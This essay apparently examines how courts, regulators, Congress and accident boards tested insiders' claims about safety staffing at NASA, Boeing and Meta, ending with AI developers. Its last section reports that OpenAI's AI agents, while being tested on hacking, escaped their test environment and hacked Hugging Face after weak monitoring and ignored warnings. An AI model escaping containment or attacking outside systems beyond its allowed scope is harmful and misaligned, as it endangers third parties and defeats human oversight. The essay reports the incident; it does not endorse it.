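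An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the SEC checked Haugen's claims and rejected them, found them true but not illegal, or never looked at them closely. The SEC generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so by December 2026 it could no longer seek one over the statements in the 2021 complaints, unless Facebook had agreed to extend the deadline. The agency has up to ten years to seek some other remedies. An expired deadline would not show that Facebook's statements were true.

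### Boeing's settlement over the 737 MAX

The SEC did act publicly on Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX. In November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing assured the public that the plane was safe. It did not mention that an internal review had identified MCAS as a safety issue, or that the company was already redesigning the software. In April 2019, after the second crash, chief executive Dennis Muilenburg said that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although he had seen information that cast doubt on this.

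On 22 September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million, and Muilenburg agreed to pay $1 million. The SEC charged them with negligence, so it did not have to prove that they meant to deceive anyone. It could compare specific assurances with what Boeing knew when it gave them, whereas many of Haugen's complaints concerned broad claims about effort. Boeing's penalty was more than 60 times what the FAA proposed in 2025 for hundreds of manufacturing violations.

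Boeing and Muilenburg neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations. The agency called its conclusions "findings", but no judge heard evidence against them. The SEC also did not need to consider whether Boeing had spent enough on testing MCAS, because the case was about what the company said after the crashes.

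## What can courts extract, and when do they reach no finding?

Courts can make a company hand over internal records and make its executives answer an opponent's questions under oath. But a court decides only the legal claims before it, and the parties often settle before it decides the facts. Boeing has paid billions of dollars over the 737 MAX without a trial on whether it neglected safety. Two New Mexico juries found in 2026 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had misled the public. Apparently no jury has decided whether either company had enough safety staff.

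### From complaint to appeal

Insiders can usually sue only over how their employer treated them. Their claims that the employer neglected safety therefore tend to reach court when an injured customer, a shareholder or a state attorney general sues.

| Stage | What happens to an insider's claim | How it can drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | The plaintiff repeats it as an allegation, often without an oath | The plaintiff missed the legal deadline or has no right to sue over it |
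| Motion to dismiss | The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law | They would not, even if true |
| Discovery | Each side demands documents and written answers from the other | The claim is irrelevant to the case, or the records are privileged |
| Depositions | Lawyers question witnesses under oath before the trial | The parties settle and the transcript stays secret |
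| Summary judgment | The judge asks whether the evidence leaves a real dispute for a jury | There is too little evidence to support the claim |
| Trial and verdict | Witnesses testify and face cross-examination | The parties settle mid-trial, or the verdict turns on something else |
| Appeal | A higher court looks mainly for legal errors and usually accepts the jury's view of the facts | The court overturns the verdict on a legal point |

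The opposing side usually first tests an insider's claim under oath in a deposition. John Barnett, the Boeing quality manager whose retaliation complaint went to the Labor Department, died partway through his deposition. In federal court, each side can normally take up to ten depositions of up to seven hours, whereas a House member usually has five minutes to question a witness at a hearing. The company's lawyers can ask the insider which events he saw himself and which he heard about from colleagues. The insider's lawyers can question the company's managers about their own e-mails.

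Each side can demand only material that is relevant to the case and worth the cost of finding. A plaintiff who sues over a misleading statement about hate speech might not get the payroll of the team that removes hate speech. Privilege protects confidential legal advice, including advice about a company's safety research, unless the advice furthers a fraud. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia applied that exception and ruled that Meta could not withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers on how to handle findings about teenagers.

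The public may not see the documents a plaintiff obtains. A protective order lets the parties use confidential material in the case but forbids them to publish it. Outsiders may see a document if a lawyer shows it to a jury or a judge unseals it. If the parties settle first, they often have to return or destroy their copies.

### How Boeing's shareholders got its board minutes

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, and Section 220 of that state's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records. The shareholder must send a written demand, under oath, stating a proper purpose. Investigating mismanagement is a proper purpose if the shareholder has some credible basis for suspecting it. After two fatal crashes, that basis was not hard to show. If the company refuses or fails to answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask a judge to order the inspection.

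A plaintiff normally gets no documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, but may need detailed facts to survive that motion. Section 220 lets a shareholder get documents before that ruling. Boeing's shareholders obtained about 630,000 pages this way, more than the company gave the House Transportation Committee.

The shareholders then brought a derivative suit, suing Boeing's directors and officers on the company's behalf. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a central risk only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring it or knowingly ignored the system's warnings. The shareholders relied heavily on the board's minutes. Before the second crash, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. The shareholders also alleged that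 there was no process for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors.

On 7 September 2021, in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main oversight claims against Boeing's directors go ahead but dismissed the claims against its officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Because Boeing had every reason to produce any minutes that helped its directors, Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist" (quoted by the law firm Weil, 2021). The gaps in the minutes therefore counted as evidence against the directors, whereas a missing record after the door plug blowout left the NTSB unable to say who did the work.

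Zurn had to accept the alleged facts, and she ruled only that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, not that they had neglected safety. Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers would pay. Boeing also promised to add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson programme for employees' concerns. The directors admitted no wrongdoing and never had to explain the minutes at trial.

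Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the case in a series of Delaware rulings that exposed directors to personal liability after product safety disasters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their oversight in a form they can show shareholders. Boards that follow this advice may oversee safety better, or may only keep better minutes. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' inspection rights under Section 220 mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders could still discover that a board never discussed safety, but would find it harder to get e-mails in which engineers complained about safety.

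### What Boeing admitted to prosecutors

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The same day, it signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company, promising to drop the charge if Boeing kept to certain terms for a set period. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of about $244 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

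Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. In November 2016 the two learned that MCAS, the software later involved in both crashes, could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA had understood. They did not tell the agency, and neither its training report nor pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS. According to the agreement, the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and senior managers had not facilitated it.

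Both sides had negotiated that text, and no witness faced cross-examination over it. It addressed neither the claim that managers had rejected synthetic airspeed because of its cost nor the hours Boeing cut from avionics testing. A company that wants to settle has good reason to admit a narrow offence by a few employees, and prosecutors who accept the admission no longer have to prove anything wider.

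One of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, did go to trial. Prosecutors had a message from November 2016 in which he wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours.

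Forkner's acquittal does not disprove Boeing's admission, because the two concerned different offences. Boeing admitted conspiring to obstruct the FAA, while prosecutors accused Forkner of defrauding airlines and had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The jury also did not find that he had been honest with the FAA. But the acquittal is a reason for caution about the version of events that Boeing accepted without contesting it, because the only jury to hear the prosecutors' account of Forkner's conduct was not persuaded that he was guilty.

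Prosecutors did not consult the crash victims' families about the 2021 agreement, and the families challenged it in court. In October 2022, after hearing evidence, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the 346 people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime because they would not have died without the conspiracy. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, says he "proved" this in a 2025 post for The Volokh Conspiracy. The ruling is one of the few causal findings in the history of the MAX. But the judge traced the crashes to inadequate training, and the inadequate training to a lie, so he did not have to consider Boeing's spending on safety.

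The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. Boeing and the department reached a non-prosecution agreement instead on 29 May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing again had to admit to conspiring to obstruct the FAA and had to pay or invest $1.1 billion, as Flying's *Judge Approves DOJ’s Motion to Drop Case Against Boeing* reported.

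That sum included $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. The court file therefore records how much Boeing must spend on safety in future, although nobody had to establish how much it had spent before or how much it needed to spend.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 at the government's request. According to FlightGlobal, he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no legal basis for blocking it. Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to step in, and on 31 March 2026 it ruled that the Justice Department had not violated their rights (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Boeing will not stand trial on the charge unless another court reopens the case.

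Boeing also used an admission to narrow the families' lawsuits. In November 2021 it accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian Airlines crash and conceded that the MAX had been unsafe. In return, the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. Only compensation remained in dispute, so a jury did not need to hear why Boeing had designed the aircraft that way.

### Five proceedings against Meta

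State attorneys general can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and more than 40 of them sued Meta over its platforms' alleged harm to young users. Individuals and school districts also sued. Several cases reached trial in 2026, and a New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation went to trial separately.

| Case | Evidence that the court heard | What the jury or judge decided | Money |
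| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child safety, New Mexico jury, March | Internal documents, former employees, undercover accounts that posed as children | Meta misled the public about risks to young users and took unfair advantage of children | $375 million |
| Addiction, Los Angeles jury, March | A claim by one individual against Meta and YouTube | The two companies were liable | $6 million |
| Child safety, New Mexico judge, August | Three weeks of further testimony | Meta's platforms were a public nuisance | $567 million |
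| Child safety, federal jury in Oakland, August | Two whistleblowers, an expert, internal documents, part of an executive's testimony | Nothing, because the parties settled | Up to about $17 billion |
| Privacy and moderation, New Mexico jury, September | Public statements, video depositions of Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg | 26 of 29 statements were misleading | $25 billion |

Meta said it would appeal against all three New Mexico decisions, so a higher court could still reduce or overturn them.

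The Oakland case produced a good deal of evidence but no verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried it for a coalition of 29 states that had sued in 2023. The judge fully denied Meta's motion for summary judgment, which sought to end the case without a trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). On 10 August, an appeals court also dismissed Meta's attempt to rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

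Jurors then heard from Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had worked on safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor in 2019. He testified that young users had harmful experiences at much higher rates than Meta acknowledged publicly, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reported that Mosseri had promoted the feature in public, but that 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, according to an internal document.

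Another exhibit was a 2023 slide about Meta's response to regulation, which read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, a product design director who had co-written the presentation, said he did not remember writing that slide. Mosseri was due back on the stand the next day. Instead, the judge received a settlement at 6 a.m. and approved it within hours, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

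The jury therefore never decided whether Mosseri had misled anyone or whether the slide described what Meta did. The slide proves that someone at Meta wrote the sentence, but a jury might have read it as company policy or as a loose remark about the industry, and Meta's lawyers could have argued for the second reading. Meta denied liability. Its directors had already avoided a verdict in July 2025 by settling a Delaware shareholder suit over privacy on the second day of trial, before Zuckerberg testified.

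News reports put the Oakland settlement at between $16.7 billion and $18 billion, partly because some of the money depends on what other platforms do. The Daily Journal reported guaranteed payments of $1.2 billion a year for ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) gave Meta's own figure of about $12.7 billion for the guaranteed part.

The settlement may still help future insiders. Meta must give an independent auditor broad access to information and let him talk to the attorneys general. A court order also bars the company from making misleading statements about its safety features, and the states can enforce it without first proving a new violation of consumer law. An employee who knows that a statement about those features is false will have somewhere to take the evidence, though the auditor's job is to check compliance with the settlement, not to hear every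 complaint about Meta.

### What the New Mexico juries decided

New Mexico's first case against Meta relied partly on a state investigation in which agents posed as children online and recorded sexual solicitations and how Meta responded. On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure* reported that the $375 million penalty was the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations.

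Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase without a jury. In a 68-page ruling, he compared the platforms' effects on children to pollution that spreads beyond a factory. The changes he ordered included monthly limits on teenagers' use and closer review of reports of child sexual abuse, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reported that he said Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm or to features such as infinite scroll. So a court can find that a product harms children and still lack the power to change the parts the state blames.

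The September case came closer to Frances Haugen's complaints. New Mexico had sued in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the jury considered 29 public statements by Zuckerberg, Sandberg and others. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) lists the five categories of statements: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the company's promised investigation of Cambridge Analytica. Jurors found wilful violations in all five. Haugen had told the SEC that Facebook misled investors about hate speech and about exempting prominent accounts from its rules, and the jury found against the company on both subjects.

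The jury found that the state had failed to prove its case on Meta's statements about removing graphic violence and fake Covid cures, about fact-checking, and about removing posts that promoted hate crimes after the 2017 attack in Charlottesville, according to KANW's *New Mexico jury overwhelmingly sides with state* (2026). The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds* reported that Meta had argued the state picked out snippets and ignored nearby passages in which the company admitted its work was imperfect. The split verdict suggests that jurors considered the statements individually.

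We can learn much less about Facebook's conduct from the size of the penalty. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations in a state of about two million people, apparently by counting the same residents again for different statements. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew found that state law warranted more than $219 billion but reduced this to $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reported that Meta's lawyer Matt Nicholson had argued that the jury never found that anyone in the state had seen or heard the statements or been harmed by them. If he is right, the verdict establishes that Facebook's statements misled the public, but not what effects followed.

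### Did a jury ever rule on safety staff?

Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the first New Mexico jury that the company invests in safety because doing so is both right and good for business. Plaintiffs found internal requests for more safety spending. Massachusetts, which sued Meta separately in 2023, quoted an August 2021 e-mail in which Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg to invest more in users' wellbeing. The e-mail is strong evidence for an insider's safety claim because a senior executive wrote it and was not trying to win a lawsuit.

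But none of the reported verdicts includes a finding on how many people Meta needed or whether it refused to pay for them. Staffing was not among the five categories in the September case. One of the 29 statements may have mentioned headcount, since Facebook often cited the number of people who worked on safety and security. Even if one did, the jury would have decided whether the statement was misleading, not whether the number was enough.

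The verdicts may also give less detail than an insider would want, because jurors answer questions on a form without explaining their reasons. When a jury finds that a statement about hate speech was misleading, outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on a former employee, an internal document or Zuckerberg's deposition. A judge who tries a case without a jury usually has to put the findings in writing, so Biedscheid's 68 pages may be more useful to an insider than the much larger September verdict.

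Courts still have advantages over the other bodies. The two sides want opposite results, so each has a reason to look for records that hurt the other's case. Zuckerberg had to answer the state's questions in a deposition, and jurors could compare his answers with Facebook's documents. Cross-examination also protects the company against an insider who exaggerates. In Congress, nobody cross-examined Haugen on her account of her team's backlog.

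The strongest objection is that the law, not the insider, determines what question a court answers. This limit comes more from the laws that plaintiffs used against Boeing and Meta than from courts themselves. California, for example, required nursing homes to provide at least 3.2 hours of nursing per patient each day, and in 2010 a jury there awarded about $677 million against Skilled Healthcare, a nursing home company, for falling short. The jury could rule on staffing because the law set a number that the plaintiffs could compare with the company's records. The company later settled for a small fraction of the award.

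## How long did each body take, and did any establish what was spent on safety?

Both shuttle inquiries reported within seven months of the accidents they investigated. The NTSB and the House Transportation Committee each took about a year and a half to report on Boeing, and the first jury verdict against Meta came more than four years after Frances Haugen testified. None of these bodies established how much any organisation had spent on safety. Congressional auditors who were not investigating an accident produced the nearest official figure, about $124 million for safety offices at NASA's centres in 1990.

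The table gives the position in December 2026. Where there is no finding, it shows how long the insider waited without one.

| Inquiry | Subpoena power | Sworn evidence | Start | Finding | Time from event | Time from claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers Commission | No | Yes, at hearings | 3 February 1986 | 6 June 1986 | 129 days | 310 days (Boisjoly's memo) |
| Columbia board | No | Not in confidential interviews | 1 February 2003 | 26 August 2003 | 206 days | 2,923 days (Garcia's letter) |
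| NTSB, door plug | Yes | Yes, at its hearing | January 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 536 days | Up to 6.5 years (internal reports) |
| House, 737 MAX | Yes, apparently unused | Interviews usually unsworn | March 2019 | 16 September 2020, by Democratic staff | 556 days (second crash) | 830 days (Pierson's e-mail) |
| Barnett's complaint | A judge could order evidence | Unfinished deposition | 2017 | None before he died in March 2024 | No finding | About 7 years without one |
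| Haugen's SEC complaints | Yes, in a formal investigation | None made public | 2021 | None published | Over 5 years without one | Over 5 years without one |
| Boeing's criminal case | Yes, through a grand jury | Hearing on victims, but no trial of Boeing | January 2021 (charge) | Ruling on victims in October 2022, no verdict | About 4 years to the ruling (first crash) | No insider's claim tested |
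| Trials against Meta | Yes | Yes | 2021 and 2023 (New Mexico's suits) | First verdict on 24 March 2026 | 1,631 days (Haugen's testimony) | 1,631 days (Haugen's testimony) |

The Columbia investigation took 206 days, counted from the accident on 1 February to 26 August.

The last column depends on which warning it counts from. On 19 January 2003, 219 days before the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported, Rodney Rocha sent an e-mail asking about inspecting Columbia's wing. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, had written to President Clinton on 25 August 1995 that job cuts were creating the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. The board's report quoted his letter eight years and a day later. Rocha's e-mail is the better starting point for the damaged wing, and Garcia's letter is the better one for safety resourcing.

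### Why some inquiries finished sooner

The president gave the Rogers Commission a deadline and was waiting for its answer. Its members took their oaths on 6 February 1986 and reported exactly 120 days later. The Columbia board took more than three times the 60 days first planned. Deadlines need someone to enforce them. The law gave the Labor Department 60 days to investigate John Barnett's retaliation complaint, but the complaint took more than three years to reach a judge.

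About 6,000 people from NASA, its contractors and other government agencies worked on the Challenger investigation, according to figures from the Rogers Commission. The executive summary that the House Science Committee reprinted says the Columbia board had a staff of more than 120 and the support of some 400 NASA engineers, while more than 25,000 searchers looked for debris. The NTSB had 429 employees for all its cases.

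A single physical event gives investigators something definite to explain. On 13 February 1986, 16 days after the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission got its first evidence, from film and flight data, that a booster joint might have failed. The September 2026 jury in New Mexico had to consider 29 public statements about several subjects. Even in the door plug case, where the NTSB had the plug itself, the investigation took 536 days, partly because the agency also examined years of training and paperwork at Boeing.

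Punishing someone takes longer than explaining an accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board left questions of personal responsibility to NASA's management and Congress, so it did not have to prove anyone's guilt or give anyone a chance to answer charges. A court must do both, and the loser can appeal, as Meta plans to do in New Mexico. The 1,631 days in the table therefore cover only the time to a first decision, which a higher court may change.

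### Does a subpoena save time?

The two shuttle commissions lacked subpoena power and were the fastest bodies in the table. But they were investigating a government agency that the President could order to cooperate, and contractors that depended on that agency for business. Haugen's former employer had no comparable reason to open its files to the SEC, so the difference in speed does not show that subpoenas slow an inquiry down.

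Boeing is a somewhat fairer comparison because several bodies asked it for records. It gave similar volumes to the House committee, which apparently never used a subpoena, and to its shareholders, who could have gone to court if it refused. The NTSB apparently also relied on requests, and waited two months for a full list of door workers. The House committee had the same subpoena power over the FAA, but found the FAA's parent department slow to respond.

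These cases are too few and too different to measure the effect of a subpoena, but they suggest that cooperation depends more on what an organisation stands to lose by delay than on whether the investigator has a subpoena power it rarely uses. A subpoena matters most when the organisation would otherwise refuse, and even then a determined witness can delay enforcement for years, as Don McGahn did with the House.

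### What the inquiries learned about NASA's safety staff

The Rogers Commission formally found that staff cuts had limited the safety organisation and that Marshall's safety workforce had shrunk while the number of flights rose. It thought NASA had wrongly assumed that a shuttle in routine service needed less checking. It was also struck that no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call on the evening before the launch.

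But the chapter on safety does not report how many posts Marshall lost or how much money NASA saved. Its notes on the staff reductions there cite an interview with Wiley Bunn, who ran Marshall's reliability and quality office. Bunn was well placed to know, but as the head of a shrinking department he also had a reason to blame its failures on a lack of staff. He was candid about those failures, though, telling the Commission that his office already had the data on O-ring damage but nobody had assembled it properly to show the trend, which "just jumps off the page". Either the existing staff or a larger one might have done that work.

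The Columbia board published far more numbers. The White House requested $4,128 million for the shuttle programme in the 1993 fiscal year and $3,208 million for 2003, a cut of 22 percent. The programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, while NASA as a whole lost 13 percent. The shuttle workforce fell by 42 percent, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Within that total, NASA's own employees fell by 55 percent, from 3,781 to 1,718, and those at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

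These figures confirm the measurable part of Garcia's warning. He worried about the government engineers at Kennedy who checked the contractors' work, and NASA's shuttle staff there fell from 1,018 in the year he wrote to 615 in 2002. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA had eliminated safety personnel and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

It was less clear at the time whether the cuts made the shuttle unsafe. In 1994 the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises government, attributed the first reductions mainly to greater efficiency. In 1995 NASA's outside safety panel attacked plans for less oversight as complacent, but in November 1996 it concluded that the changes had not inadvertently created unacceptable risks. In 1999 another team warned that the wish to save money was weakening the programme's ability to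 manage risk, and by early 2000 NASA's leaders had accepted that the reductions had gone too far.

Garcia was right that NASA was cutting too deeply, but the second team of engineers he wanted to keep at Kennedy would probably not have saved Columbia. The foam came off a fuel tank built in Louisiana, and managers then decided against photographing the wing. The argument linking resources to the accident rests more on the loss of experience across the programme. The board listed "years of resource constraints" among the accident's organisational causes, along with schedule pressure and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety.

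Harold Gehman had already told senators in May 2003 that NASA's safety officials sat beside the decision-makers but had almost no staff, money or engineering expertise behind them. His description suggests that counting the safety officials at a meeting would reveal little, because an official without engineers to run an analysis can object but has trouble showing that the objection is right.

### The auditors' $124 million

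The shuttle's budget paid for astronaut training and booster assembly as well as inspections, so a 40 percent cut in the total does not show what happened to safety spending. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, came closer to isolating safety spending. Its *Space Program Safety* (1990) calculated that safety offices at NASA's centres received over 90 percent of their budgets, about $124 million, from the offices whose projects they checked and from those offices' superiors at headquarters.

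GAO auditors checked whether NASA had made its safety organisation independent, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. They decided that NASA's way of funding it prevented complete independence, and recommended that NASA pay for safety work separately from the programmes under review. By 2003 NASA still had not done so. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia board, objected that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported.

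Even the $124 million covers only the centres' safety offices. An engineer who redesigns a booster joint to stop it leaking does more for safety than most inspectors, but his salary is counted under engineering. The figure is still useful because it shows who spent the money and who controlled it. The auditors obtained it without an accident or an insider's complaint prompting them.

### What the inquiries learned about Boeing

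The House Transportation Committee's staff blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on Boeing's missed opportunities to make the design safer. The committee listed production pressure among the reasons, along with flawed technical criteria and wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But the closest it came to measuring the resources for safety was the 2012 slide on the 2,000 hours that Boeing cut from avionics testing.

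Two thousand hours is roughly a year's work for one full-time employee, and the 11,000 further hours that Boeing considered cutting is a year's work for five or six. These are tiny amounts for a company that spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks over seven years. One could conclude from the hours alone either that the cuts were too small to matter or that Boeing was willing to economise on testing when it hardly needed the money.

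Other official figures on Boeing have the same gap. The count of 900 eliminated inspector jobs does not show how many inspections the factories still needed, or how well production workers did the ones they took over. The estimate that experienced workers had become much scarcer on the 737 is more informative about skill, but it came from a Boeing executive. The $455 million in Boeing's 2025 agreement with prosecutors covers only future work.

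### Facebook's 40,000 people

In September 2021, Facebook said that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016.

The 40,000 people included content reviewers, many of whom worked for outside firms, and people who protected the company's systems. Facebook had 2.8 billion users, or about 70,000 for each of these people. Nobody could tell from the total how many investigated espionage or how many could read Burmese.

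Reorganisations are equally hard to see in a total. Haugen said that Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team after the 2020 election, while the company said it had moved the work into a larger group. The published headcount could have been the same whether the team's staff kept doing similar jobs, which would have changed little, or moved to less urgent projects, which would have weakened Facebook's protections.

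Newspapers reported in October 2021 that a more specific internal document taken by Haugen indicated that 87 percent of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States. Facebook responded that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. That was a reasonable objection to treating 87 percent as the American share of all spending on misinformation. But Facebook did not publish a breakdown that would have let outsiders calculate that share, and no official inquiry is known to have obtained and published one.

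### Why NASA's money was easier to trace

The White House, Congress and NASA each left a record of the shuttle budget. In 1997 the White House requested $3,150.9 million for the shuttle and Congress approved the full amount. NASA then moved $190 million of it to the International Space Station. Comparing the request, the appropriation and NASA's operating plan shows when the money was moved and where it went. Someone who saw only the appropriation would think the shuttle had everything its managers wanted.

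GAO was also following the shuttle's costs long before Columbia was lost. Two months before Garcia wrote his letter, GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1995) reported that the programme still needed at least 10 percent more money than it expected to get in each of the next five years, and that managers doubted they could cut enough. GAO said its auditors had also examined the effect on safety. GAO can do this kind of work because an agency must account to Congress for public money every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

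Published cost figures still need careful reading. GAO calculated that the shuttle's operating costs fell by 8.5 percent between the 1992 and 1994 fiscal years, or 12.3 percent after inflation. The Columbia board later reported a 21 percent fall between 1991 and 1994. The extra year may explain much of the difference, but GAO and the board may also have counted different costs.

The board's workforce table could mislead readers even more. Contractor employees attributed to Kennedy fell from 7,208 in 1996 to 539 in 1997 because NASA had given much of the shuttle's operation to a single company, United Space Alliance, and began counting all of the company's employees under the Johnson Space Center, which managed the contract. An insider who cited the Kennedy figures as evidence that the workforce had collapsed would have had an official source but been badly wrong. The board explained the change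 in a note under the table.

Companies usually don't tell investors what they spend on safety. American accounting rules require public companies to report broad categories of spending, such as research and marketing, but not a separate figure for safety. A company that volunteers one, including an AI developer, can decide what to count and can change that definition the next year without restating earlier figures.

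Even an honest company can find it difficult to define spending on safety. A system that removes fake accounts protects Facebook's users from fraud, but it also protects the advertising business from worthless clicks. Synthetic airspeed would have been both a safety feature on the 737 MAX and an ordinary part of the aircraft's design. Counting only people who do nothing but safety work misses most of the engineering that prevents accidents, but a broader definition can include almost everyone, since few engineers would say that their work has nothing to do with safety.

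Outsourcing can make a public agency's spending as hard to follow as a company's. When United Space Alliance took over shuttle operations, it also took over safety inspections that NASA employees had done. The contract's total value was public, about $12.8 billion including its first extension, but it does not separate the cost of inspections from that of mission planning or spare parts.

An insider can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing staff with workload. Haugen could say that her team could handle only a third of its cases without knowing what share of $13 billion went to countering espionage. Similarly, the Rogers Commission found that Marshall's safety workforce shrank as flights increased. That finding does not depend on how NASA defined safety spending, though the numbers would have made it stronger.

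## Who has tried to test insiders' claims about AI developers' safety resources?

Lawmakers, regulators and outside researchers have questioned OpenAI about safety, and a jury heard a former employee describe its safety teams. None of them has published a finding on whether the company gave safety work enough people or computing power. In 2024, five senators asked about the computing power OpenAI had promised for safety work, and received a letter in reply. In 2026, members of Congress asked mainly about AI systems that had hacked other organisations. No committee appears to have subpoenaed OpenAI over any of this. Nobody appears to have tested a former Anthropic researcher's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI.

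### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About half a dozen people then told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent.

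That August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 20 percent of the company's computing resources would go to safety, according to CapEdge. This differed from the original promise in both size and scope. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and had a million three years later, the original promise would require 20,000 chips and Altman's would require 200,000. But Altman's promise covered safety work of every kind, while the original covered only research on controlling very advanced AI. If OpenAI counts the computing it uses to train ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, it could reach 20 percent without giving long-term research anything extra.

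Both sides could therefore be telling the truth. The Superalignment team may have had too few chips while OpenAI as a whole spent heavily on safety. The original promise also set no annual minimum, and its four years do not end until July 2027. To settle the matter, an investigator would need OpenAI's definition of safety work and its records of who used its chips each month.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety teams. It broke up Superalignment in May 2024 and, that October, a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more capable AI. It also moved Aleksander Madry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI said Madry would still work on safety in his new role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. It also said it was spreading Superalignment's work across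 its other research groups. Facebook gave much the same explanation when it dissolved its civic integrity team, and both companies' explanations are hard for outsiders to check.

### Two warnings and a resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into software. The agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.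 Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, said OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

The Times saw the e-mails, so the evidence for the warning does not depend on the employees' memories. It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Casar (2026) noted in a letter to Altman that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let the tests continue both times. This suggests that part of the problem was how OpenAI responded to warnings, which more monitoring would not have fixed. However, OpenAI said in October that when it ran its new monitors on records of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That result supports the two employees, although the people who built the monitors already knew what kind of attack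 to look for.

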